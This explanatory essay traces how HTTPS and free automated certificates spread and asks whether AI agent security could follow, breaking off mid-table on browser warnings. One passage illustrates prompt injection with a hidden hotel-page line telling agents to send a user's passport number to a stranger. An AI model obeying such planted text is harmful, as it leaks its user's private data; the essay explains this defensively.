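# How HTTPS and Certificate Transparency Were Adopted, and Whether AI Agent Security Could Follow

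## Why did most websites go without encryption for twenty years?

HTTPS is the encrypted and authenticated form of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages between a website's server and a visitor's browser. Netscape, an early browser company, created it in 1994. *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018) recounts that people at first thought of it as something for credit cards. For two decades, shops, banks and login pages used it, but most of the web did not. Between about 2015 and 2020, its share of page loads rose from a minority to nearly all. HTTPS is now a security baseline, meaning a minimum protection that nearly every participant has because going without it has serious drawbacks or is impossible.

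### What HTTPS protects

A visitor's request crosses equipment that belongs to other people, such as a café's wireless router, the internet provider's network and the networks beyond it. With plain HTTP, whoever controls that equipment can read the page and change it. *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues about the free certificate service of that name, lists the threats as government spying and censorship, internet providers that profile their customers and inject advertisements, and network devices that insert malicious code.

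*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, describes three protections that HTTPS provides against these threats. Confidentiality means that nobody in between can read the traffic, and integrity means that nobody in between can alter it. Server authentication means that the browser is connected to the intended site and not to an impostor.

HTTPS protects the connection and little else. An eavesdropper can still see the server's name if the browser sends it unencrypted when connecting, and can infer something about the contents of encrypted messages from their lengths. Attackers can still exploit flaws in a site's own code. HTTPS also doesn't show that a site's operator is honest, since fraudsters can use it too.

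Authentication needs somebody to vouch for the server. The site's operator generates a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public, and applies to a certificate authority (CA). The CA checks that the applicant controls the site's name and then signs a certificate, a file that ties the name to the public key. When a visitor connects, the server presents this certificate. The browser checks that the name matches, that the certificate has not expired, and that the chain of signatures leads back to a CA in its root store, the list of CAs that a browser or operating system trusts. If the server also proves that it holds the private key, the browser and server agree on encryption keys and the page loads without the visitor having to do anything.

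Whoever maintains a root store has a good deal of power, because a CA removed from the list loses its business. For example, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) describes a plan for Chrome to stop trusting CA keys of one common type (ECDSA P-256) on 15 March 2027, as part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. After that date, Chrome users will see a full-page warning on any site that still depends on such a key. However, a careless or compromised CA can sign a certificate for a site that never asked for one. That danger was an important motive for Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs in which anyone can inspect certificates.

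### Page loads and websites

HTTPS spread slowly at first. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) put the number of web server certificates below 300,000, at a time when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS carried around 30-45% of Chrome page loads in 2015 and 95-99% around 2020, and has largely levelled off since. Much of the remainder is visits to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page or a company intranet. No CA can check who owns 192.168.0.1, because many networks use that address. Excluding private addresses raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. HTTPS use was high enough for Chrome to become stricter. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues,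 2026) announced that by October 2026 Chrome was asking all users for permission before making an insecure connection.

Counting websites instead of page loads gives a much less flattering picture of the early years. In February 2017 more than half of desktop browsing already ran over HTTPS. Yet when Felt and colleagues scanned sites on the Alexa popularity ranking, support fell steadily with rank:

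| Sites scanned, February 2017 | Share supporting HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Top 100 | 87% |
| Top 1,000 | 70% |
| Top 10,000 | 60% |
| Top 100,000 | 51% |
| Top million | 40% |

Even these figures include sites that offered HTTPS only to visitors who asked for it. Just 10% of the million sites used it by default, redirecting every visitor to the encrypted version.

Both pictures are correct. Suppose ten sites receive half of all visits and 990 others share the rest. If the ten switch to HTTPS, half of all page loads become secure while 99% of sites have done nothing. Real web traffic is also concentrated. *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete*, an article from SIDN, the registry for Dutch .nl names, cites a Google estimate that the top 100 sites account for about a quarter of all web traffic. Page loads are the better guide to how exposed visitors are, while a count of sites better shows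 how many operators have had to be persuaded. The long tail of less visited websites makes up most of that count.

Small differences between published figures for HTTPS use mean little, because the figures also depend on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search Google for "cats" and read the same nine insecure results. One opens each result in a new tab, so the encrypted results page loads only once and 10% of that person's page loads use HTTPS. The other goes back to the results page after each one, loading it again each time, so the share is 50%.

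The two ways of counting now give much closer results. W3Techs' *Usage of Default protocol https as site element broken down by ranking* (2026) reports that 90.1% of all websites and 96.5% of the top 1,000 used HTTPS by default in July 2026. But the share depends heavily on what counts as a website. SIDN found valid certificates on only 48% of .nl sites, but about 30% of .nl names are parked, with no real site, and others lead to abandoned sites.

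### Why operators held back

Cost was the most obvious obstacle. In 1995 Netscape charged $1,495 for its basic server software and $5,000 for a version that could handle secure card payments. By 2006 the software was no longer the issue, but a certificate cost from $20 to almost $1,000. Aas and colleagues estimated that in 2015 the five largest CAs charged an average of $178 a year for a single-site certificate.

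HTTPS also took work to set up and maintain. Usability studies that Aas and colleagues cite found that administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, and they had to do it again every year or so. About 13% of the certificates in a 2013 survey were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site, and roughly a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them. An expired certificate sets off a browser warning, so an operator who tried HTTPS and then forgot about it could end up worse off than one who never tried. Aas and colleagues founded a free, automatic CA and so have an interest in this diagnosis, but a programmer writing in *History of HTTPS Usage* also gives the bother of certificates as the main reason for having left several small personal sites unencrypted.

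Encryption was also harder for companies that hosted many sites on one machine. In the original design, the server had to present its certificate before it received the name of the requested site, so each encrypted site needed its own internet address. An extension published in 2003 fixed this by having the browser send the site's name first, but software that lacked the extension was slow to disappear. Windows XP never supported it, and neither did the early Android versions that still made up 41% of Android use in July 2013.

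Large sites worried more about speed than about price. When Gmail added an option to encrypt whole sessions in 2008, Google warned users that "https can make your mail slower", and Facebook gave a similar warning in 2011. The worry had some basis at first, but less each year. Netcraft's *Firesheep brings session hijacking to the masses* described the computing burden as shrinking in 2010, and by 2019 Aas and colleagues called it negligible in typical applications.

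Sites funded by advertising also depended on other companies. Browsers do not let an HTTPS page load scripts from an insecure source, so a publisher that switched before its advertising suppliers did risked losing advertisements. *Timeline of HTTPS adoption* records that in March 2015 a writer for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the industry's trade body, called on advertisers to switch. A month later Google promised to encrypt the vast majority of its display advertisements by the end of June. These dates suggest that the industry was late, but they do not show how many publishers were waiting for it.

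The underlying problem was that the site's operator bore the whole cost of encryption, while the accounts stolen by eavesdroppers in cafés belonged to visitors. In a hypothetical case, a small site would gain $30 a year from encryption, perhaps because a few customers trust it more. Its owner would pay $178 a year for a certificate and spend an hour installing it, which the owner values at $50, for a net loss of $198. If a thousand visitors each valued the protection at a dollar, the site and its visitors together would be $802 better off, but the owner would receive none of the visitors' $1,000 benefit.

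| Illustrative case | Owner's result with HTTPS | Owner's result without | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid certificate, manual work | −$198 | $0 | Abstain |
| Free certificate, manual work | −$20 | $0 | Abstain |
| Free certificate, no work | +$30 | $0 | Adopt |
| Paid certificate, $250 penalty for abstaining | −$198 | −$250 | Adopt |
| Free certificate, manual work, $25 penalty | −$20 | −$25 | Adopt |

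Losing customers to a browser warning would work as well as a fine. With these numbers, a free certificate alone would not persuade the owner, because the hour of work remains. The penalty would have to exceed $198 if nothing else changed, but only $20 if the certificate were free. Lowering the cost of encryption and penalizing sites that go without it reinforce each other, which is one reason it is hard to tell how much each contributed to what happened after 2015.

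### The problem of going first

The invented site makes its decision without considering what other sites do, but the value of some protections depends on how many others have them. Ozment and Schechter modeled the adoption of such protections. In their model, each user *i* faces a fixed cost of adoption, *cᵢ*, and receives a benefit *bᵢ(A)*, where *A* is the set of users who have adopted. The benefit never shrinks as *A* grows, and a user adopts once *bᵢ(A)* exceeds *cᵢ*. When hardly anyone has adopted, the benefit may be less than the cost for every user. Nobody adopts then, even if all of them would gain from adopting together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

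To draw the curves they use a formula in which each new adopter adds a little less than the one before. If *x* is the share of users who have adopted and *M* is the benefit to each user at full adoption, the benefit is

*B(x)* = ln(1 + (*e*ᴹ − 1)*x*).

Setting this equal to a common cost *c* gives the tipping point, the share beyond which adoption continues unaided:

*x* = (*e*ᶜ − 1) / (*e*ᴹ − 1).

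With *M* at 3 and *c* at 2, in arbitrary units, a third of users must adopt before the rest follow. Halve the cost to 1 and the tipping point falls to 9%. A subsidy can therefore do more than its size suggests. (The numbers are again only an illustration. Ozment and Schechter drew their curves to show the logic and did not fit them to data.)

Authentication is also difficult because a browser that reaches a shop's page over plain HTTP cannot tell whether the shop never adopted HTTPS or an attacker is impersonating it. Accepting the page gives up most of the benefit of authentication, but refusing every such page cuts the user off from all sites without HTTPS, which in 2006 meant nearly the whole web. Refusal blocks fewer sites only as adoption rises, so a browser could hardly have introduced Chrome's 2026 prompt twenty years earlier.

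Ozment and Schechter describe several ways to get a security protection adopted. An authority can require it of everyone, or of just enough users to pass the tipping point. Designers can bundle it with something people already want. A large organisation may gain enough internally to go first, as companies did when they bought fax machines to connect their own offices. Groups can agree to adopt it together, or someone can subsidise the cost. By 2006 HTTPS had a partial mandate, because Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it. The merchants complied, but adoption stopped well short of the tipping point.

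The model fits browsers better than it fits small websites. A blog's readers are equally safe from eavesdroppers whether or not other blogs encrypt, so the owner's problem was less waiting for others than paying for a benefit that went to readers. The number of other sites using encryption mattered because browsers could penalise plain HTTP only once it had become unusual.

### What changed between 2010 and 2014

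By 2010 many sites encrypted only the login page. After login, the site recognised visitors by a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sent unencrypted with every later request. Anyone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and take over the account. Specialists had known this for years before Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher turned the attack into Firesheep, a Firefox extension that anyone could use. *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption* (Prince, 2010) dates its release to 24 October 2010, at a security conference in San Diego. Netcraft counted 26 sites that it worked against at launch, including Facebook and Twitter. In a talk that December, *Firesheep*, Butler and Gallagher (2010) reported 919,997 downloads.

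GitHub, a site where programmers share code, responded within ten days by encrypting whole sessions for all its users, which it had previously done only for paying customers. Facebook and Twitter added optional HTTPS early in 2011. Twitter made it the default for logged-in users a year later, and Facebook began to do so in November 2012. Gmail had already switched its users to HTTPS in January 2010, before Firesheep, but Firesheep made the danger very hard to dismiss as theoretical.

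In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how widely the agency monitored internet traffic. According to *History of HTTPS Usage*, this changed what technical people thought HTTPS was for. Many came to think that everything should use it, not just purchases and logins. The clearest case of cause and effect is Wikipedia, whose operators announced that August that they would speed up their move to HTTPS because they appeared to be a specific target of the agency's XKeyscore system. Google encrypted all searches in September. Facebook is a weaker example because its rollout had begun seven months before the disclosures, according to *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*, although *History of HTTPS Usage* counts the company's July 2013 announcement of encryption by default among the reactions to Snowden.

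YouTube followed in 2014 and was sending half its traffic over HTTPS by September. Switches by sites this large greatly increased the share of page loads that used HTTPS, but barely changed the number of websites that did. In April 2016, only 5% of the Alexa top million used HTTPS by default. Firesheep and Snowden had given companies with reputations to lose and engineers to spare more reason to switch, but the owner of a small site still faced the same bill and the same hour of work.

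### From websites to agents

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with tools, websites and accounts. It might read someone's email, find a flight and pay for it. The agent runs inside an agent host, the product or platform that controls what the agent may connect to, somewhat as a browser accepts or rejects certificates. It often connects to tool servers, services that offer data or actions through a standard protocol such as the Model Context Protocol.

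AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a hotel's web page could contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any agent reading it to send its user's passport number to a stranger. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the page private and unaltered in transit and confirms that it came from the right server.

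Agents therefore need their own protections, and somebody will have to pay for them, quite possibly on behalf of people who never notice. The history of HTTPS can help us judge whether a comparable minimum could be made universal for agents, but only to the extent that we can tell which pressures led small sites to adopt HTTPS after 2015.

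## How did free, automatic certificates reach small websites?

In 2015 the price of a certificate and the work of installing one gave owners of small websites good reason to stay with plain HTTP. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that opened to the public that December, gave certificates away and let software handle most of the installation. Many owners didn't even have to run the software, because their hosting company obtained the certificate for them.

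### Getting a certificate before 2015

Prices varied widely around the average of $178 a year. Aas and colleagues report that in mid-2015 GoDaddy charged $69 for a certificate covering a single name and Symantec charged $399, although browsers treated the two identically. A wildcard certificate, which covers all the subdomains of a name (such as shop.example.org and mail.example.org), averaged $766 at the same five CAs. StartCom had offered free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged for revocation, the cancelling of a certificate before it expires. That became a problem in 2014, when a bug called Heartbleed put servers' private keys at risk and many sites suddenly had to revoke their certificates.

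After paying, the buyer had to generate a pair of keys, use obscure commands to produce a certificate signing request (a file containing the site's name and public key), prove control of the name to the CA and wait, sometimes for days. The buyer then had to edit the server's configuration files. A 2015 experiment by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that an experienced administrator needed one to three hours for all this, according to the *2019 Annual Report* (2019) of ISRG, the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt. Renewals multiplied the work for large organisations. The Bavarian government's IT centre had 1,500 certificates to renew each year before it switched to Let's Encrypt in 2019.

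For *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing* (2017), Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues gave 28 students two hours each in December 2015 to set up HTTPS on a machine running Apache, then the most common web server software. The researchers had selected the students for their scores on a security quiz, and 17 had configured HTTPS before. Each student played the administrator of a company facing a security audit and talked through the work while a researcher took notes. A mock CA issued the certificates through a very simple web page, so the students didn't have to pay or deal with a real CA's procedures.

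Four of the 28 students still had no working setup when time ran out, and only four earned a plain A on a standard test of security settings. The students consulted 60 websites on average, some of which gave outdated or conflicting advice. Nineteen had to redo the signing request, most often because they had entered the wrong name, and six tried to send the CA a certificate they had signed themselves. A lab study of students doesn't measure how often real administrators failed, but the owner of a hairdressing salon would presumably have done worse than students who had passed several security courses.

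### A new CA that browsers already trusted

In 2012, a group at the University of Michigan and EFF was designing a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while a group at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was trying to build a free CA. Neither group knew that the other was working on a similar idea. They joined forces in May 2013 and founded the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt.

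Anyone can sign certificates, but the signatures are useless until browsers trust the signer. ISRG could apply to the root stores, but it might take years for a newly accepted CA to be on the trusted list in most Android phones. ISRG looked into buying an established CA's root key, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million, and made a few unsuccessful offers. In October 2014, it reached an agreement with IdenTrust, a CA that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted.

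Under the agreement, IdenTrust signed a certificate for Let's Encrypt's own signing key. A browser could then follow the signatures from a website to Let's Encrypt and on to IdenTrust, which was in the browser's root store. This cross-signature made Let's Encrypt's certificates work in nearly every browser from the first day, and neither browser makers nor visitors had to change anything. The new CA therefore avoided the bootstrapping problem that Ozment and Schechter described, since a site that adopted its certificates got the full benefit even if no other site did. Public service began on 3 December 2015, and by August 2018 all the major root stores had accepted ISRG's own root as well.

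### How ACME works

ACME, the protocol that came out of the merged project, lets a server prove control of its name and collect a certificate with no human involved. Suppose a florist runs a server for example.org and installs an ACME program on it. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The program creates a pair of keys for an account and registers the public one with the CA.
2. It sends an order listing the names it wants on the certificate, here example.org and www.example.org.
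3. For each name, the CA generates a random token and sends it back with a list of the challenges it accepts as proof of control.
4. The program picks the HTTP challenge and places a file containing the token at a prescribed address on the florist's site.
5. It notifies the CA, which tries to fetch the file over the internet.
6. Once the CA has found the right file for every name, the program sends a signing request with the public key that the website will use.
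7. The CA signs the certificate and returns it.

A good program also installs the certificate. ACME has no separate renewal procedure, so the program requests a new certificate before the old one expires.

The check works because a stranger can't normally put files on the florist's site. Owners can instead place the token in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. In the three months to late September 2019, 86% of 266 million successful challenges used the file and 13% used DNS.

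An attacker who can redirect traffic between the CA and the site can still fake this proof by answering the challenge in the owner's place. By 2019 Let's Encrypt was experimenting with checking from several networks at once to make this harder. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one type of challenge let customers of some hosting companies get certificates for other people's sites on the same server, because those companies let customers upload certificates for names they didn't own. Let's Encrypt disabled that challenge immediately and later replaced it.

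Automation made HTTPS easier and faster to set up in a study by Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues (2019), *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot*. In the study, 31 computer science students set up HTTPS twice, once by the traditional route and once with Certbot, EFF's free ACME program, and half started with each method. With Certbot, 28 succeeded, including all 16 who succeeded by the traditional route. For those 16, the median time was 65 minutes by the traditional route and 18 minutes with Certbot.

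The same people did both tasks, so differences in skill can't explain the gap, and the time limits (three hours for the traditional route, two for Certbot) favoured the traditional route. With Certbot, however, three of those 16 students forgot the "www" version of their site's name and got a certificate that didn't match it, which sets off a browser warning. Most of the trouble in the traditional task came from Apache's configuration files and had little to do with cryptography, which may be why a program that edits those files helped so much.

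### Ninety days and less than a cent

Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, whereas other CAs traditionally offered one year or more. Aas and colleagues chose the short lifetime partly to encourage owners to automate renewal. An owner may put up with renewing by hand once a year, but few will do it every quarter when a program can do it for them. Ninety days is still long enough for manual renewal where automation isn't possible. A short lifetime also limits the damage from a stolen key, because some browsers and other programs never check whether a CA has revoked a certificate. By early 2019, only 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came after the old certificate had expired, whereas roughly 20% of certificates used to lapse.

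Free certificates and automation also depend on each other. A CA that pays people to check applications has to charge for their time, and a program that renews certificates automatically is much less useful if it stops working whenever a credit card expires.

By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million names. It spent about $3.0 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time staff the following spring. It first issued a million certificates in a day in September 2018 (ISRG, 2025). At a million certificates a day, the 2018 budget works out to less than a cent per certificate. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of the money.

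### Hosting companies

Most small site owners rent space from a hosting company that controls the server, so they can't install Certbot themselves. Before Let's Encrypt, these companies often offered no HTTPS or told customers to upload their own certificates. At GoDaddy's list price of $69 a year, a host buying certificates for 100,000 sites would have paid $6.9 million annually, although a buyer that large could surely have negotiated a lower price. Let's Encrypt's certificates were free, so the host only had to set up the software.

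Hosting companies adopted Let's Encrypt quickly. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) used public certificate logs to trace Let's Encrypt's first year and attributed 68% of its growth to hosting companies. Three companies that obtained certificates in bulk for their customers accounted for 47% of the names covered. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and Moura, 2016) concluded that Let's Encrypt was succeeding at the cheaper end of the hosting market. By 2019, around 200 hosts had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Roughly half of all names with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through cPanel, a control panel that many hosts use.

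These are counts of certificates, which protect no one until a server uses them. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate were using it.

In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) scanned the Alexa top million websites on 31 August 2017. They found that 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the other 990,000, the long tail. They then matched sites to hosting companies by IP address. Between December 2017 and April 2018, they opened accounts at eight of the largest hosts to see what a customer would experience.

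| Host | Share of long-tail sites | Of these, share with valid HTTPS | Did the host switch it on automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 9.4% | 80.6% | Yes |
| Amazon | 5.8% | 60.0% | No |
| Google | 2.8% | 59.2% | On some services |
| Digital Ocean | 1.3% | 50.7% | No |
| OVH | 3.4% | 49.2% | Yes |
| Hetzner | 1.3% | 42.8% | No, but free on request |
| Owner's own servers | 2.4% | 25.4% | – |
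| GoDaddy | 2.4% | 23.8% | No, and usually for a fee |

Cloudflare, a content delivery network (CDN) that relays pages from websites to their visitors, included a certificate by default even on its free plan. GoDaddy's cheapest website builder had no HTTPS option, and a certificate cost $75 on one of its other plans. GoDaddy was one of the five largest CAs, so giving certificates away would have undercut its own business. In January 2019, nine of the 1.6 million HTTPS names on GoDaddy's own server software used Let's Encrypt.

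The hosts in the middle of the table are harder to explain. OVH turned on HTTPS automatically but was barely above the long-tail average, while Amazon did better without doing so. OVH's default may have applied only to new sites. The researchers also opened their accounts months after the scan, so hosts may have changed their policies in between.

Mirian and colleagues looked for other explanations too. They measured how far a site's age predicted HTTPS using mutual information, which tells us how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For age *A* and HTTPS support *H* the formula is

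*I*(*A*; *H*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *h*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *h*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*h*))],

summed over every combination of age and support. If old and new sites supported HTTPS equally often, *p*(*a*, *h*) would equal *p*(*a*) *p*(*h*), and the sum would be zero. If age settled the question completely, it would be about 1. For long-tail sites dated by the registration of their names, the result was 0.003. Two checks by hand on samples of 100 sites gave 0.13 and 0.18, but small samples tend to inflate this measure.

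Knowing whether Let's Encrypt's tools could configure a site's server software automatically was just as uninformative, again giving a result of 0.003. The students succeeded with Certbot, but they had been told to install a certificate. Certbot makes the job easier for people who have decided to do it, and most owners of small sites perhaps never considered it.

Price seems to have mattered. Let's Encrypt's free certificates made up about 17% of certificates on long-tail sites and 4% on the most popular sites. Among sites that changed certificate authority, 29% of long-tail sites moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% of popular sites.

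Mirian and colleagues estimated that if the 20 largest long-tail hosts moved all their customers to HTTPS, long-tail adoption would rise from 40% to 69%. Their scan measured adoption at 45%, not 40%, so the projection is only a rough guide.

### Do careful owners choose careful hosts?

All this evidence is correlational. Perhaps people who care about security choose Cloudflare, which also sells protection against attacks, and would have used HTTPS with any provider. The scan's figures can't rule this out, because Cloudflare had less than a tenth of long-tail sites. If 45% of owners wanted HTTPS, there would have been more than enough of them to account for every long-tail site on Cloudflare.

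Two details in the same data are some evidence against the idea. First, popular sites at Amazon and Google used HTTPS noticeably more than obscure ones, as one would expect if the owner's skill and budget mattered, but this gap nearly disappeared at Cloudflare and OVH, which turned HTTPS on for everyone. At Cloudflare, 77.3% of popular sites and 80.6% of obscure ones used it. Second, organisations that ran their own servers, and so presumably had some technical staff, had HTTPS rates almost as low as those of GoDaddy's customers.

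Bulk conversion is better evidence. When a host obtains certificates for all its existing sites, their owners get HTTPS without doing anything, and they can't have chosen the host for a feature it didn't yet offer. The website builder Wix, for example, used Let's Encrypt to provide HTTPS to all its users. The host clearly made the switch for sites like these, but it is uncertain how many owners would otherwise have done it themselves. Aertsen thought the small customers of such companies would not have. That seems right for most of them, given the money and time a certificate had required, but nobody appears to have tested it by tracking sites at two hosts before and after one of them changed its default.

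The largest hosts that gave every customer a certificate accounted for only 34% of the domain names Let's Encrypt covered in 2019. At other large hosts, such as Amazon and Digital Ocean, customers had chosen Let's Encrypt themselves.

Let's Encrypt increased the number of encrypted sites far more than the share of encrypted page loads. In January 2019, it had issued 57% of all valid certificates, but its certificates secured under 4% of new HTTPS connections in Firefox's test version because the busiest sites used other certificate authorities.

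Some sites that used Let's Encrypt already had HTTPS. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed in the Alexa top million from 2015 to 2019. The number without HTTPS fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of 41,780. Let's Encrypt served 30,229 of the sites at the end of the period. Even if all of those had lacked HTTPS in 2015, other CAs must have supplied at least 11,551 of the sites that adopted it. The true number is probably much higher, since three-quarters of the long-established popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had switched from another CA. However, the sites in the study were unusually successful, and free certificates had the most to offer less popular sites.

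### Shorter certificates and a dominant issuer

Let's Encrypt has continued to grow. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, said it serves more than 700 million websites, while acknowledging that ISRG can't take all the credit for the spread of HTTPS. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) gives it 54.5% of the certificates issued in the four weeks to 19 June 2026, with Google's free CA second at 13.5%. The exact share is doubtful, because TechnologyChecker's totals imply that Let's Encrypt was issuing almost 90 million certificates a day, about nine times what ISRG reported in late 2025. Counting issued certificates also favours CAs with short-lived ones, because a CA whose certificates last 90 days issues about four times as many per site as one whose certificates last a year.

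Automatic renewal is becoming a practical necessity for everyone. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, has decided to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to 47 days by March 2029. Arghire (2026) reports in *Let's Encrypt Cuts Default Certificate Validity to 64 Days* that Let's Encrypt will cut its default to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in 2028, before that deadline. An owner renewing by hand would then have to do it about eight times a year. If each renewal took an hour and an hour of work cost $50, that would come to $400 a year, more than twice the average price of a certificate in 2015.

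Shorter lifetimes also leave less time to recover when something goes wrong at the CA. On 20 October 2026 the outage tracker Pingoru recorded a disruption at Let's Encrypt, where an unusual number of validation checks were failing when they should have passed. Existing certificates keep working during such a disruption, so a short outage does little harm. But a program that renews when a third of the lifetime remains has 30 days to keep trying with a 90-day certificate and only 15 with a 45-day one. It will also have to repeat the proof of control far more often. The Russian technology news site OpenNET reports in *В феврале Let's Encrypt перейдёт на 64-дневные сертификаты* (2026) that a completed check now remains valid for 30 days but will last only seven hours from February 2028.

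Because ACME is an open standard, a site that relies on Let's Encrypt can switch to another CA in an emergency if its software supports one. But not every site has another CA available. Let's Encrypt is one of the few CAs that issue certificates for Iran's .ir names, and in 2019 nearly all the .ir names with certificates, about 792,000, relied on it. As an American organisation, ISRG must follow US sanctions, which already prevent it from serving certain people and limit what it can do for some governments. If the US tightened those sanctions, a large part of the Iranian web could struggle to renew its certificates, and the existing ones would expire within three months.

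## What did browser warnings and restrictions achieve?

Free certificates made HTTPS cheap, but they gave site owners who had never thought about encryption no reason to start. Browser makers could give them one, because nearly every visitor reaches a site through a browser. Browser makers can warn users that a page is insecure, withhold features from it, or block it. The power to block pages makes them gatekeepers, parties that can cut others off from users. For most of the web's history, though, they mostly informed users rather than restricting pages.

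### What people saw in the padlock

Browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of an encrypted page and little or nothing beside the address of an unencrypted one. This only works if people notice when the padlock is missing, and mostly they don't. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, describe a 2007 laboratory study in which every participant entered a password during online banking tasks even after researchers had removed the padlock and the "https" prefix.

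In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues asked people about the symbols while they were browsing. Between May and September 2015, volunteers installed a Chrome extension that offered them a short survey when they opened a suitable page. Nearly all of the 733 people who answered about the green padlock connected it with security. Another 596 answered about the white page symbol that Chrome then used for plain HTTP, and only 21.2% understood that it meant a lack of security. Slightly more, 23.8%, described the menu that opens when you click on it. Around 90% of the respondents were men, and many had heard of the survey through technology websites, so the general public would probably have done worse.

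People who did notice the padlock often misread it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and later asked what the padlock meant. Only 11% thought it meant a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% thought it meant a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% didn't mention a secure connection but expected something else, such as protection from phishing, which uses fake sites to steal passwords.

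In the same survey, 74% of those who saw a padlock said they would probably go ahead with their order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon. Respondents had just been asked to judge whether the shop was trustworthy, which few people stop to do while shopping, and this may explain why the result seems to contradict the banking study. The effect is unwelcome in any case, because the padlock made people more willing to buy from a shop whose honesty nobody had checked.

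Fraudsters can get padlocks too, since whoever registers mybank-login.example can prove control of that name to a CA. When Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon in September 2023, it noted that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed the padlock. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite research in which more people clicked on phishing links or typed passwords into phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

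CAs sold a more expensive product, the extended-validation certificate, that was supposed to help. Before issuing one, a CA spent days or weeks checking which legal entity was behind a site, and browsers then displayed that entity's name next to the address. Customers did not always recognize the name. For example, visitors to the budgeting site mint.com saw "Intuit Inc."

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether hiding these names changed how people behaved. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the names from a random 1% of users, and the researchers compared those users with another 1% who still saw them. Each group contained millions of browsers. Both groups submitted about 43 forms per 100 page visits, accepted Chrome's offer to fill in saved card details about 56% of the time, and stayed on the pages about equally long. The one clear difference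 was that people who saw the names opened Chrome's page information panel more often, on 0.25% of page loads instead of 0.02%. They rarely did anything once the panel was open, so many of those clicks may have been accidents.

The researchers also made 60 comparisons across the 20 most visited sites with such certificates. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one difference remained significant. People visited one site less when its name was hidden. The experiment imitated an attacker with a perfect copy of a real site, so it can't rule out that a missing name would have made someone look more closely at a less convincing copy. Still, the case for keeping the names was weak. Hunt notes in *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* that Chrome and Firefox had both announced by August 2019 that they would stop displaying them.

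Thompson and colleagues wanted browsers to warn users about problems rather than confirm that a connection was secure. The slides for their 2019 paper compare this to a car dashboard with a light for a faulty engine instead of one for a working engine. Chrome had already dropped the word "Secure" from encrypted pages in 2018, leaving only the padlock, and its developers planned to eventually remove that too.

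### Warnings that stop the page

Browsers already had a warning for certificates that fail their checks. It fills the window and stops the page from loading, but on most sites the user can click through it.

Security experts commonly assumed that everyone clicked through browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million warnings in May and June 2013. Firefox users clicked through only 7.2% of malware warnings and 33.0% of certificate warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of certificate warnings.

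Part of that gap comes from how the browsers counted. If someone met two sites with faulty certificates, left the first and visited the second nine times, Firefox would show two warnings and record one click-through, a rate of 50%, because it remembered exceptions. Chrome forgot them, so it would show ten warnings and record nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. The published rates leave out those warnings, which made up a fifth of all Chrome's certificate warnings, although users might have been most inclined to turn back at those sites. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this omission could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The Firefox figure is also based on only 10,976 warnings, all from test versions of the browser.

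The warning's design explains some of the rest. When Google briefly showed Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, the share who turned back rose from about 30% to 44%. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then designed a new warning, described in *Improving SSL Warnings*, and tested it on users of Chrome's pre-release versions in June and July 2014. The old text said that the site's certificate came from an entity the computer's operating system didn't trust. The new text said that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. The new design had a bright blue button for going back and hid the link for continuing to the site behind the word "Advanced".

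| Warning shown | Users who turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
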